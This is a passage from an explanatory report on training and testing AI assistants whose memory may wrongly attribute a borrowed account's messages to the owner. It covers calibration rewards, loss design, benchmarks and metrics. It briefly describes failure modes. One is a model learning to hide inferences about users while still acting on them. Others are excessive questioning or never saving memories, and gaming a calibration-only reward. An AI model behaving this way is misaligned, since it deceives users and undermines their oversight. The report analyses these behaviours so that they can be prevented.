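The last row shows why the speaker's identity isn't enough as a label. Nothing in the message reveals that her father is typing, and the assistant doesn't need to know. Training the model to recognise him anyway would teach it to guess.

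The splices should also resemble real sharing. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested a voice assistant with two users who alternated after every question, which suits a shared living-room speaker. Someone who borrows a laptop will probably keep it for a whole conversation. Song and colleagues found workplace accounts with up to thirty users. A training set needs all these patterns, plus many accounts that only one person uses.

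It is hard to be sure that a chat history comes from only one person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) grouped conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, by hashed IP address. That was reasonable for studying personalisation, but a family sharing one address would count as one user. A developer who used such histories as single-person examples could teach the model that a change of speaker is normal for one person. It would be safer to recruit people who confirm that nobody else uses their account.

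### The PAT dataset

Al-Ratrout and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called PAT (Personalized Agent chaT), which has 58,289 turns of conversation from 133 invented people. They used GPT-4o to extract profiles from an older set of conversations between humans, with details such as age, career, values and emotional triggers. Another model, LLaMA-405B, then wrote sets of 40 linked questions, and their answers, for each person in 12 situations, including job interviews, travel and family assistance.

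PAT is easy to splice because the speaker of every turn is known. GPT-4o rated a sample of 300 turns at 4.99 out of 5 for fluency and 4.21 for helpfulness, but those ratings don't measure whether the 133 people sound different from one another. The people may well sound alike, since one model wrote all their questions.

Synthetic personas also leave out much of what makes behaviour in families hard to attribute. Ana and her father share a home, relatives and perhaps a taste in films, while PAT's personas have no such ties. PAT was also not built to include borrowed accounts, pasted emails or an owner whose life has suddenly changed.

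Some of PAT's answers could teach bad habits. In one example, someone who works for a youth charity asks where to buy books. The answer recommends independent bookshops, partly because a culture of reading is "vital for underprivileged youth". A model trained on many answers like this might bring up people's jobs when they only want the name of a shop.

Real conversations are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 1,983 facts that a model had extracted from the chats of 77 real and synthetic users. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the chats were real. In about 54% of the cases they marked as uncertain, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Unlike these, another 16% of the uncertain cases were clearly failures of attribution, because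 the model had mistaken the content of a task, such as the "five years of marketing experience" in a fictional cover letter, for a fact about the user.

The researchers used the annotators' labels to train a small model to flag doubtful facts. It caught 93% of the problematic ones, though about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. In a trial with 250 facts, they sent the flagged ones back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

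### Examples, preferences and consequences

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce good examples. *HabitusMem* describes a model trained this way to write memories with their evidence, scope and current status. Of its roughly 34,000 training examples, the most important were the 18,529 that showed how to turn a history and a request into records. Without them, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of personalised answers fell from 53.7% to 38.7%. Other models had written many of the example records, and the final preparation checked their format but not their facts. People should check that each record names the right person, or the new model will copy the older models' attribution mistakes.

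The model that answers questions also needs training. In ten tests, the HabitusMem writer correctly marked a preference as withdrawn every time, but one answering model followed that record in only one test and the other in only two. Neither answering model had been trained to use these records. An assistant can therefore save a correction correctly and still ignore it, so the training examples should include answers that leave out a withdrawn memory.

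In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that score well. This works well for teaching wording, such as how to ask whether to save something without accusing anyone. It works poorly for teaching accurate memory, because raters see the reply but not what the assistant saved. Ana's father might rate a helpful answer about insulin highly even though the assistant was adding his illness to her profile.

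In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses and receives a score for what happens. This can cover many sessions, which matters because a false memory from May may do no harm until Ana asks for a cake recipe in June. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, trained a memory manager on histories of 25 sessions. They compared its memory with the correct version and used this reward for updates:

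0.8 × (right content in the right place) + 0.1 × (valid format) + 0.1 × (economy)

The first part falls when the manager omits a fact or adds one that doesn't belong. The assistant with this manager successfully completed 40.8% of sessions, compared with 20.6% for Claude Code's built-in memory. In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach, labelling synthetic conversations with the correct change to memory and basing the reward on edit distance, the number of changes that separate two versions.

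Qin and colleagues used histories that each belong to a single user, so their result concerns memory in general. A developer could adapt the reward to teach attribution by counting a fact as correctly placed only if it is saved in the right person's memory store.

This kind of training works poorly when every attempt makes the same mistake. The manager learns from comparisons between attempts, so if all of them file the insulin under Ana, it has no example of what to do instead. Qin and colleagues dealt with such cases by showing a "teacher" copy of the model what was wrong with the memory, then training the manager to follow the teacher's guidance at that point.

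Reinforcement learning also suits feedback from real use. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that a developer in this setting sees only the outcome of the action the assistant took. If Ana deletes a memory, the assistant probably shouldn't have saved it, but nobody learns what would have happened if it had asked. In a spliced history, by contrast, the trainer knows who the speaker is and can score every possible response.

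### What people want from memory

Training an assistant to use memories more often doesn't necessarily improve its answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, who supplied an editable profile of themselves and questions from their ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one answer using nine entries from the person's profile and notes, and another using none. The participants then said which answer they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

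| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers had selected questions for which memory changed the answer substantially, so these percentages don't describe ordinary chats.

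They then trained a reward model to predict the choices from 12 features of each pair:

*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂)

The formula works like the one for TalkTuner's probes. *p* is the chance that someone prefers the answer with memory, each *x* is a feature, such as the difference in length, and the constant *b* sets the starting point. On 291 clear preferences, this model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't learned from. A language model asked to judge directly predicted 58.1%, and always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. When ten participants repeated their judgments three days later, they agreed with 73.9% of their earlier strong preferences, so there may be little room for improvement.

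The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. Relevant memories and justified assumptions also counted in favour of an answer, while unwarranted assumptions counted against it. An assistant trained on this score might therefore learn to add headings before it learned to use memories well. The study predicted preferences but didn't train an assistant on them.

Zhang and colleagues' annotators were also selective. They reviewed 3,969 pairs of a prompt and a fact about a user, and judged that about 20% of the facts should affect the answer, while five language models chose 40% to 60%. Reinforcement learning on the human labels made a small model more selective. The share of its chosen facts that people also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant facts it found fell from 94% to 67%.

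Even when models received only facts that people considered relevant, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human judgments. The ratings may have been harder to predict because annotators were judging on behalf of strangers.

Apart from the cover-letter errors, both studies' findings concern memory use in general, and neither study tested what happens when someone else is typing. Shared accounts also create a problem with ratings that these studies didn't face, because the person who rates an answer may not be the person whose memories shaped it.

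### Rewarding an honest probability

To weigh its options well, an assistant needs well-calibrated probabilities about who is speaking. Suppose the model outputs *q*, its probability that the speaker is a co-user. The trainer looks up the true speaker and sets *y* to 1 for a co-user or 0 for the owner. The model's penalty is (*q* − *y*)², known as the Brier score.

If the true chance of a co-user is *p*, the average loss is

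*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last part doesn't depend on *q*, so the model does best by reporting *q* = *p*. If the chance is 27%, the average penalty is 0.197 for reporting 0.27, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, 0.27 for certainty that it is Ana, and 0.73 for certainty that it is somebody else.

If the model were rewarded only for naming the right person, it would do best by always naming Ana, which is right 73% of the time, and it would gain nothing by expressing doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that this kind of reward would produce overconfidence.

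Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on general-knowledge questions by rewarding correct answers and subtracting the Brier score from the reward. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

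The reward for correct answers was essential, because models trained on the Brier score alone learned to answer almost every question wrongly with near-zero confidence (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*). A model that predicts who is typing can't exploit the score this way, because its answer doesn't change who is typing. But it could ask "Who is this?" and then report certainty, so the trainer should record *q* before the model asks anything.

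The training data also need a realistic share of sessions from co-users. In the earlier example, an alert multiplied the odds that a co-user was typing by 18. If half the training sessions come from co-users, the probability after an alert is 95%, and a well-calibrated model will learn to give that figure. On Ana's account, where co-users are rarer, the correct figure is 27%. Developers should vary the share between training accounts and give the model each account's past sessions, so that it learns to estimate a lower probability on accounts that co-users rarely use.

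### Adding the cost of each mistake

The full loss also has to cover what the assistant does:

loss = (*q* − *y*)² + questions + wrong memories + lost memories + disclosures

As in the earlier insulin example, asking a question has a loss of 2, and wrongly saving or losing the fact has a loss of 20. Suppose revealing something private to the wrong person has a loss of 100. The table shows the loss if the model reports a 27% chance of a co-user. In the last column, the true chance is also 27%.

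| Response to the insulin message | Her father is typing | Ana is typing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save it as Ana's | 20.53 | 0.07 | 5.60 |
| Never save it | 0.53 | 20.07 | 14.80 |
| Ask before saving | 2.53 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Ask, but mention Ana's pregnancy test | 102.53 | 2.07 | 29.20 |

Asking never has the lowest penalty in hindsight, but the assistant sees the same message whether the account's owner or someone else wrote it, so it has to learn the response with the lowest average penalty. Penalising every question also means the trainer doesn't have to decide which ones were needless. A useful question still lowers the total penalty by preventing a larger one.

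The penalty for disclosure matters because better attribution can come with less privacy. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* reports that giving a model several users' profiles helped it link its answers to the right person, but also made it use more information that nobody had revealed in the shared conversation. The penalty should apply to revealing Ana's father's secrets as well as her own.

The calibration loss is never more than 1, so the other terms could easily outweigh it. The model might also report a lower *q* to avoid asking a question. To prevent both problems, the trainer can use the calibration loss only to train *q* and the other terms only to train the response.

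### How the training can go wrong

An assistant may learn to ask questions constantly if training penalises them too lightly or the training data contain too many co-users. An assistant with this problem asks about as often on single-user accounts as on shared ones. The remedy is to penalise questions more heavily and add more histories in which only the owner types.

The assistant may also learn never to remember anything. If training penalises wrong memories but not lost ones, the assistant can get a perfect score by saving nothing. Wrong memories will then become rare, but owners will have to keep repeating themselves. Penalising lost memories helps, as does including examples in which the owner really has changed. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) describes a system that stores sessions by default until it has sorted them. That prevents forgetting on a personal account, but on a shared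 one the assistant should hold memories by default.

The developer also needs to know why the assistant isn't saving things. It might have taken "Don't save my dad's diabetes" to mean that it should never save health information, or it might have understood the rule and failed to follow it. *AdaMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps such rules in plain language and revises them from user feedback. *AdaMem* tests whether the system learned the right rule separately from whether it follows the rule.

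A saved memory is useless if the assistant ignores it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 memory systems on the preferences of invented users in *Know It, Act on It*. Even the best system acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences it could recall, and the systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy. This result is also about memory in general, but it shows that a reward should depend on the assistant's later answers as well as on what it has stored.

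Stereotyping by age or gender is harder to notice, because it can improve the model's score. If most of the fathers in the data ask about insulin and most of the daughters ask about cake, the model can score well by attributing a young woman's question about insulin to her father. Stereotyping shows up as a higher false-alarm rate for people whose interests are unusual for their age or gender. To reduce it, a developer can copy each history, change the owner's age or gender but not the true speaker, and train the model to give the same *q* for the copy as for the original, unless a message contradicts a fact the owner has stated. The data should also include many people who don't fit stereotypes, as Feng and colleagues' test did.

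A model can also learn the simulator's style instead of learning to tell people apart. It might rely on formatting differences in the spliced sessions, or on differences between the language models that wrote the owner's and the guest's messages. It would then score well on generated histories and badly on real ones. To check for this, the developer can splice in sessions from the same person, prepared in exactly the same way. If the model reports a new speaker there too, it is detecting the splice. Training on these cases, using several simulators and adding real conversations should all help.

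Finally, an assistant trained on people's ratings may learn to hide what it infers about them while still acting on it, because people can dislike seeing such guesses. Ratings from an automatic judge could teach the same habit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers that mentioned a personal detail 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale than answers that didn't, while human ratings hardly differed between the two.

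If deleting a memory changes an answer whose explanation never listed that memory, this is a sign that the assistant is hiding its use of the memory. To prevent this, software should record which memories entered the prompt and show them to the user, and the reward should exclude ratings of that display. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* distinguishes facts extracted from a user's message from conclusions drawn from those facts. Training labels for guesses that the assistant never stored should make the same distinction, so that the trainer can penalise an unjustified conclusion whether or not the assistant mentions it.

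## How to test whether an assistant handles this well

An assistant can do well in training and still save the next borrowed session under the wrong name, so its developer has to test it on new people and new conversations. No published benchmark, or standard set of test questions, seems to cover a co-user who borrows an account without saying so. Several recent benchmarks test a related case, in which an assistant's memory serves a whole group.

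### What current benchmarks measure

*GateMem* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because it covers households as well as medical care, offices and education. In each of its 91 invented episodes, people tell a shared assistant things over about 220 turns. The episodes include 2,218 questions in total, which test whether the assistant gives people information they are entitled to, withholds information they aren't entitled to, and stays silent about anything a user has asked it to forget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the whole history in its prompt, did best in the household episodes. It answered 85.3% of legitimate questions fully and correctly, but failed 17.9% of the withholding tests and 2.2% of the forgetting tests.

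*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on 120,000 messages between simulated colleagues. Each question comes from a particular person, because the right answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" means a piece of text to a language researcher and a login credential to a system designer. The best memory system answered 46.0% of questions correctly, but only 27.1% of those about facts that had changed. Plain keyword search got 43.2% overall. The researchers kept only questions that a basic search-based assistant had failed, so scores on ordinary questions would probably be higher.

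*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) covers families and groups of friends, with 43 invented groups, 430 members and 1,031 questions. Four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 out of 1, while the same model scored 0.37 when it read the full conversations. One cause was that systems filed a remark under the person who made it instead of the person it described. Scores on questions about attribution rose from a range of 0.25 to 0.46 up to 0.78 when facts were filed by subject, which further supports a separate owner label. Owolabi deliberately used a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, so that strong reasoning wouldn't hide faults in the memory. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current assistant would do.

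A fourth benchmark, EverMemBench, covers a year of group chats among 170 invented employees. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) included questions that require combining information from several messages, such as what the person responsible for one task had to do next. They asked these questions in two ways.

| Model | Correct with the whole conversation | Correct with only the relevant passages |
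|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 26.5% | 88.4% |

The paper's abstract reports 26% accuracy with the right evidence supplied, but the detailed results show that Gemini-3-Flash got this score when it had to find the evidence itself. Two of the three models could combine the facts well when given them. Without the scores for supplied evidence, a developer might have tried to improve the models' reasoning when the main problem was finding the right messages.

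All four benchmarks use invented conversations. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that included an assistant. In one chat, a group planning a trip moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April, and somebody later asked for a reminder about tickets. The assistant had to use the new date although the request didn't mention a change. Testers who measured only recall would have chosen the best memory system over the same model with the full history, because it recalled facts better (0.621 against 0.570). But it did much worse at requests like the ticket reminder (0.247 against 0.431).

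Two more benchmarks concern whose wishes apply to whom. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on Muses-Bench. In one task, an engineer asks about possible salary cuts while the head of personnel asks for the total wage bill, and the model may answer only the head of personnel. Models revealed more private information as conversations went on. *MSI-Bench* (2026) uses audio of several speakers to check whether the assistant applies one person's restriction only to that person, much as Ana's diet shouldn't decide what Maya eats.

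### Why known speakers are an easier case

Most of these tests identify the speaker for the assistant. GateMem supplies an authenticated identity with every question, and Muses-Bench labels every message with its sender. On Ana's account, the only label is her login, which is wrong when her father is typing. An assistant could get a perfect score on GateMem and still record her father's insulin use as hers.

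A low EverMemBench score doesn't rule out good performance on borrowed accounts. Remembering what 170 employees said over a year is harder than keeping two people apart, so an assistant might do badly on the benchmark and well in a small family that uses separate profiles.

Single-user benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they assume one person produced the whole history. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a change in the user. The father's single evening on the laptop would count as noise. Ignoring it would keep Ana's profile accurate, but the benchmark wouldn't check what the assistant had told him about her. If he borrowed the laptop every week, his habits would look like a change in Ana.

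These histories can't serve as single-person controls either. The underlying dataset builds each artificial user from the pooled activity of about ten real people with similar interests, so a detector that found several people in such a history might be right.

### Building paired histories

The most direct test compares two histories that differ only in who wrote one session. Suppose Ana has written 60 sessions. The tester makes two copies of her history and adds one session after the fortieth, written by her father in one copy and by Ana in the other. The assistant starts with the same memory and settings for both copies and gets the same later questions. If it recommends sugar-free cake much more often in the copy with her father's session, that session is the cause.

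*HabitusMem*'s gift test used pairs of conversations that differed in one turn. A test of borrowed accounts should give a real father and daughter the same task, such as finding out what to do about medicine when skipping a meal, and have each write in their own words.

The tester should also vary the clues. In some pairs the father uses Ana's laptop and says nothing that identifies him, while in others he uses a new device, mentions his age or says who he is. The tester can then see which clues the assistant notices. One pair should have the same words, device and time in both copies. No assistant can tell these apart, so a consistent difference in behaviour means that something else in the test, perhaps a file name, reveals who is typing.

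In a third copy, the tester should tell the assistant who is typing. If it then saves the insulin correctly, its weakness is detecting who is typing. If it still saves the insulin as Ana's, better detection won't help. In a fourth copy, the tester can give it the wrong name. Al-Ratrout and colleagues left the effect of such identification errors on their voice assistant to future work. The effect matters because a confident wrong label may do more damage than no label.

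### Running the test

The order of the steps matters, because each one can change what the assistant does later.

1. **Detection.** During the added session, record how likely the assistant thinks it is that a co-user is typing.
2. **Response.** Record whether it answers normally, leaves out Ana's memories, holds new ones, asks a question, offers guest mode or requires a sign-in.
3. **Memory written.** Wait until any background merging has finished, then read everything stored about Ana.
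4. **Later answers.** In new sessions, have Ana ask for a cake recipe, ask why she felt faint after a run, and ask something unrelated to health.
5. **Disclosure.** Check whether her father learned anything private about Ana during his session, and whether Ana has learned anything about him since.
6. **Correction.** Have Ana say that she wasn't typing that evening, then repeat steps 3 to 5 immediately and after several more sessions.

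To find out whether a memory caused a bad answer, the tester can ask the same question with and without that memory. *ConMem* (2026) uses this method, keeping the model and its settings the same in both runs. It also judges the quality of an answer separately from the effect of the memory, because a language model's answers can vary even when the memory stays the same. For the same reason, each question needs several runs.

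A flaw in the test may also cause a low score. If a simulated father never mentions insulin, an assistant that saves nothing about it hasn't shown any judgement. *MemAudit* (2026) first checks whether the task gave the simulated user a reason to mention a fact, then whether the user did. It counts a failure to recover the fact against the memory system only if the fact was in the conversation.

The disclosure step must check a reply's wording as well as the action the assistant chose. In one GateMem case, a relative asked which of two medical charts was a patient's. The memory system A-Mem labelled its reply as redacted, but the reply still said that the chart concerned a sexually transmitted infection. Shared devices have also caused leaks outside such tests. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes shared voice assistants that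 could reveal one person's sensitive remark when someone else asked about the same conversation. It also reports that deletion didn't always work consistently for different users, so the tester should check each deletion as both users.

### Checking whether a correction lasts

Ana will probably notice the mistake days or weeks after her father's visit, so the test should put her correction in a later session. An immediate correction may be much easier to handle. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products with a conversation about a colleague's promotion. Both recorded the promotion's reversal if it was mentioned in the same session, but otherwise kept the outdated record.

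Even a stored correction can fail later. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) studied cases where a wrong answer had already led to other memories. After a verified correction, these older memories still crowded the right answer out of search results. The effect was nearly constant at steps 1, 10, 20 and 30, although the system had stopped writing new memories. A single check after the correction would miss this problem if the first search happened to find the right entry.

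The tester should also record what happened to each error. *KEEPER* (2026) followed an agent whose memory held two false claims, one about which room it was in and one about what was in a pot. The agent corrected the claim about the room but later got it wrong again. The claim about the pot persisted for a while, became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. If the false claim is "User takes insulin", Ana only needs it to disappear. But if she has told the assistant that her sister lives in Leeds, not Leicester, forgetting the city is still a failure.

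An assistant's answers can also give a wrong impression of its stored notes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), researchers tried to undo the effects of users' claims that agents had saved in their notes. Asking the agents to edit the notes over two turns reduced later failures from about 36% to about 30%, but roughly three quarters of the claims remained. A tester who checked only the answers could easily have thought the claims were gone, when they might still affect answers to untested questions.

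### What to count

Seven measures cover the steps above.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Co-user sessions treated as the owner's, divided by all co-user sessions |
| False-alarm rate | Owner sessions treated as someone else's, divided by all owner sessions |
| Questions per 100 sessions | Questions about who is typing or whether to save something |
| Wrong memories kept | Entries that give the owner a co-user's facts, per 100 co-user sessions |
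| Private facts revealed | Secrets that reach the wrong person, divided by secrets that could have |
| Corrections that last | Corrections that hold at every later check, divided by all corrections issued |
| Usefulness to the owner | Her score on tasks that need memory, compared with her score when nobody borrowed the account |

Some false alarms bother people much more than others, so the tester should decide before the test what counts as an alarm and report silent precautions separately from interruptions.

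A test should separately count the questions an assistant asks about who is typing on accounts that nobody shares, because there they bother the user and have almost no benefit. Asking about something the user has already answered is worse, and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) calls this "over-probing". If Ana's father has said that he is borrowing the laptop, asking again who is typing is over-probing.

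Wrong memories include anything the assistant inferred from the father's messages, such as "prefers low-sugar dinners". The most reliable way to count them is to trace each entry to the session it came from. Deng and Sinchaisri used this method to identify wrong-person facts in their test of people with the same name, so they didn't need anyone to interpret the wording. Tracing requires source labels. If the system hasn't kept them, the tester can compare the profiles from the two copies of the history.

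The tester should count Ana's private facts separately from her father's. They should also distinguish what reaches the model from what the assistant does with it, as with the borrowed logins in *Whose Credential Is It?*

The success rate for corrections should be the share of all corrections that last, including those that never worked in the total. Suppose Ana makes 20 corrections. Eighteen work at first, but three of those errors later return, so 15 of the 20 corrections last, or 75%. Dividing by the 18 that worked at first would give 83% and leave out the two that never worked. *SecondChance* (2026), which studies how agents recover from mistakes, counts corrections that agents later undo. In one group of tests, agents fixed an error in 84 runs and undid the fix in 13 of them.

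### Why one score hides the trade-offs

GateMem combines its three results into one score by multiplying them:

score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

Here *U* is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, *A* is the share of withholding tests failed and *F* is the share of forgetting tests failed. Multiplying has an advantage over averaging, because an assistant that refuses every request gets zero however well it protects secrets. But two quite different assistants can still get nearly the same score. These are GPT-5.4's results in the office episodes with two kinds of memory:

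| Result | Whole history in the prompt | Search that takes access rules into account |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate questions answered | 89.6% | 76.0% |
| Withholding tests failed | 33.9% | 19.9% |
| Forgetting tests failed | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Combined score | 56.5 | 57.0 |

The system with access rules failed far fewer withholding tests but also answered far fewer legitimate questions. The two systems' combined scores differ by only half a point, although most families would care which one they had. The formula also weights all leaks equally, whether they reveal a diagnosis or a lunch order.

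To choose between versions of an assistant, a developer can first set limits, such as no more than one interruption per 100 sessions on unshared accounts and no health secrets revealed in the whole test. The developer can then pick the version within those limits that is most useful to the owner. This leaves the trade-offs visible, and people who disagree with the limits can choose again from the same results.

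### How the share of co-users changes the result

Tests often contain equal numbers of owner and co-user sessions, because that is an efficient way to measure misses and false alarms. If co-users typed only 2% of the test sessions, the tester would need 15,000 sessions to get 300 from co-users. But a balanced test is a misleading measure of how often alerts are right.

The detector from earlier, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, raises 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones in a balanced test of 1,000 sessions. About 95% of its alerts are correct in that test, compared with 27% on Ana's account.

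Accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly, can mislead in the other direction.

| Result | Half the sessions are a co-user's | 2% are a co-user's |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: alerts that are right | 95% | 27% |
| Detector: accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Assistant that never suspects anyone: accuracy | 50% | 98% |

On an account like Ana's, an assistant that never suspects someone else is using it gets the higher accuracy, even though it misses her father every time. The tester should report misses and false alarms separately, then calculate how often alerts would be right for several plausible shares of co-users, such as 2%, 10% and 40%.

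The same effect distorts checks on graders. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a language model's judgements with a human's on whether memory had made an answer unsafe, using 855 pairs of answers. The two agreed in 90.6% of cases, but the human agreed with only 81 of the model's 161 unsafe flags. Most cases were safe, so agreement on those kept the overall rate high even though about half the flags were wrong.

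### How many trials are enough

Suppose an assistant notices the co-user in all 300 trials. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%. With that rate, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a perfect result would happen by luck about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Showing that an assistant reveals a health secret less than once in 1,000 sessions would take about 3,000 trials without a leak.

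Small tests can miss much higher error rates than large ones can. HabitusMem's memory writers recorded the gift correctly in all ten conversations, but a writer that gets 26% of such cases wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

These calculations assume the trials are independent. Three hundred sessions with three fathers are weaker evidence than one session with each of 300 fathers, because an assistant that recognises a man's typing once will probably recognise it again. The tester should report the number of people and households as well as the number of sessions.

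### When graders disagree

Testers usually have a language model grade the results because people take a long time to read thousands of memories, but the grades can be badly wrong. In the gift test, a Qwen model accepted one of the ten gift memories and a DeepSeek model accepted nine of the same ten, so a developer's judgement of the memory writer would have depended heavily on which grader they used. People had to read the memories to find that all ten mentioned the gift.

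The grading rule probably contributed to this. It rejected memories that presented jasmine tea as the user's own interest, even though the user had said they liked it. It would be better to ask two yes-or-no questions: whether the memory says the tea was for the sister, and whether it claims anything about the user that the user never said.

Language models can grade well when the question is precise. GateMem's judge looked for specified facts, and correcting its labels by hand changed the results by at most 1.04 percentage points. Feng and colleagues compared GPT-5's grades with the majority grade of three people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an assistant knew a preference and 0.84 for whether it acted on it. A second judge model agreed with GPT-5 almost as closely.

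A second judge model costs little to run and can help find doubtful cases, but its agreement with the first doesn't show that a grade is right, because both can make the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models rated legal reasoning more consistently than three people did, but the models' scores matched the people's average only weakly. That average was an unreliable standard too, because the people barely agreed on some of the ratings.

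### Adding human graders

Human grading can follow a simple procedure from *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, in which at least two people graded each of 300 answers and a third settled disagreements. For a shared account, the graders shouldn't know which copy of a history they are reading. If they know that a father wrote the session, they may see signs of him where there are none.

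When people check a model's grades, the sample should include plenty of rare cases. *MemCalib* (2026) asked a person to judge how far a memory had influenced an answer, without seeing the model's grade. The two grades matched in 145 of 150 randomly chosen cases (96.7%). They matched in all 127 cases where the memory had not influenced the answer, but in only 18 of the other 23 (78%). A tester looking for leaks should therefore have people check every flagged leak, along with a large random sample of the answers that the model passed.

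The people affected should make some of the judgements themselves. An outside grader may see nothing private in "prefers low-sugar dinners", but Ana's father would know at once what it reveals. Ana is also the best judge of whether an assistant has become less useful to her.

### Testing with real households

A developer needs to study households in which everyone has agreed to take part, because invented histories can't show how often people share accounts, what they ask when they borrow one, or whether they answer a question honestly. The developer could recruit from Song and colleagues' four kinds of sharing: families, friends who split the cost, workplaces and strangers who share through a platform. The study also needs people who never share, to measure false alarms.

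Each person, including anyone who only borrows the account, should give consent separately and in private. At the end of a session, whoever was typing could tap their name on a screen that the others can't see. People will sometimes forget, so researchers should leave unmarked sessions out of the error rates instead of assuming the owner wrote them.

The researchers could start by giving each person a few invented secrets, such as a surprise party or a made-up illness, and asking them to mention these naturally, so that a leak harms nobody. If the study later includes real conversations, participants should be able to remove a session before any researcher reads it. The results could also expose someone. In a household of two, telling Ana that the assistant had saved another person's health problem would tell her whose it was.

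People who know researchers are watching may borrow the account less or write more carefully, so the study should last long enough for them to return to their usual habits. Measuring how common sharing is would instead require a random sample of accounts. Developers need that figure to interpret every other result.

### Checking who gets the false alarms

An assistant can have a low average false-alarm rate and still often mistake one group of owners for someone else. If the rate is 4% for nine tenths of owners and 14% for the rest, the average is 5%, the same as for the detector above, but people in the smaller group have to prove who they are more than three times as often as the others.

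The tester should choose which groups to compare based on the clues the assistant uses to tell people apart. If it relies on unusual hours, it may mistake night-shift workers for someone else. If it relies on writing style, it may make the same mistake with people who switch between languages or who dictate some messages and type others. Owners who have just become ill or changed jobs should be compared as a separate group. The tester should also compare how often the assistant fails to notice a different user, because it may be worse at telling apart two sisters than a father and daughter.

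Small groups give uncertain results. If the assistant raises a false alarm for 14 of 100 owners, with one session each, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. The tester should recruit extra people from groups that seem likely to have problems, then weight the results so that these extra recruits don't distort the overall average.

If the results are worse for one group, rerunning the test with one clue removed at a time can show why. Suppose the false alarms for night-shift workers mostly disappear when the assistant ignores the time of day, and it still detects nearly as many co-users. The developer can then drop that clue for everyone without finding out who works nights.
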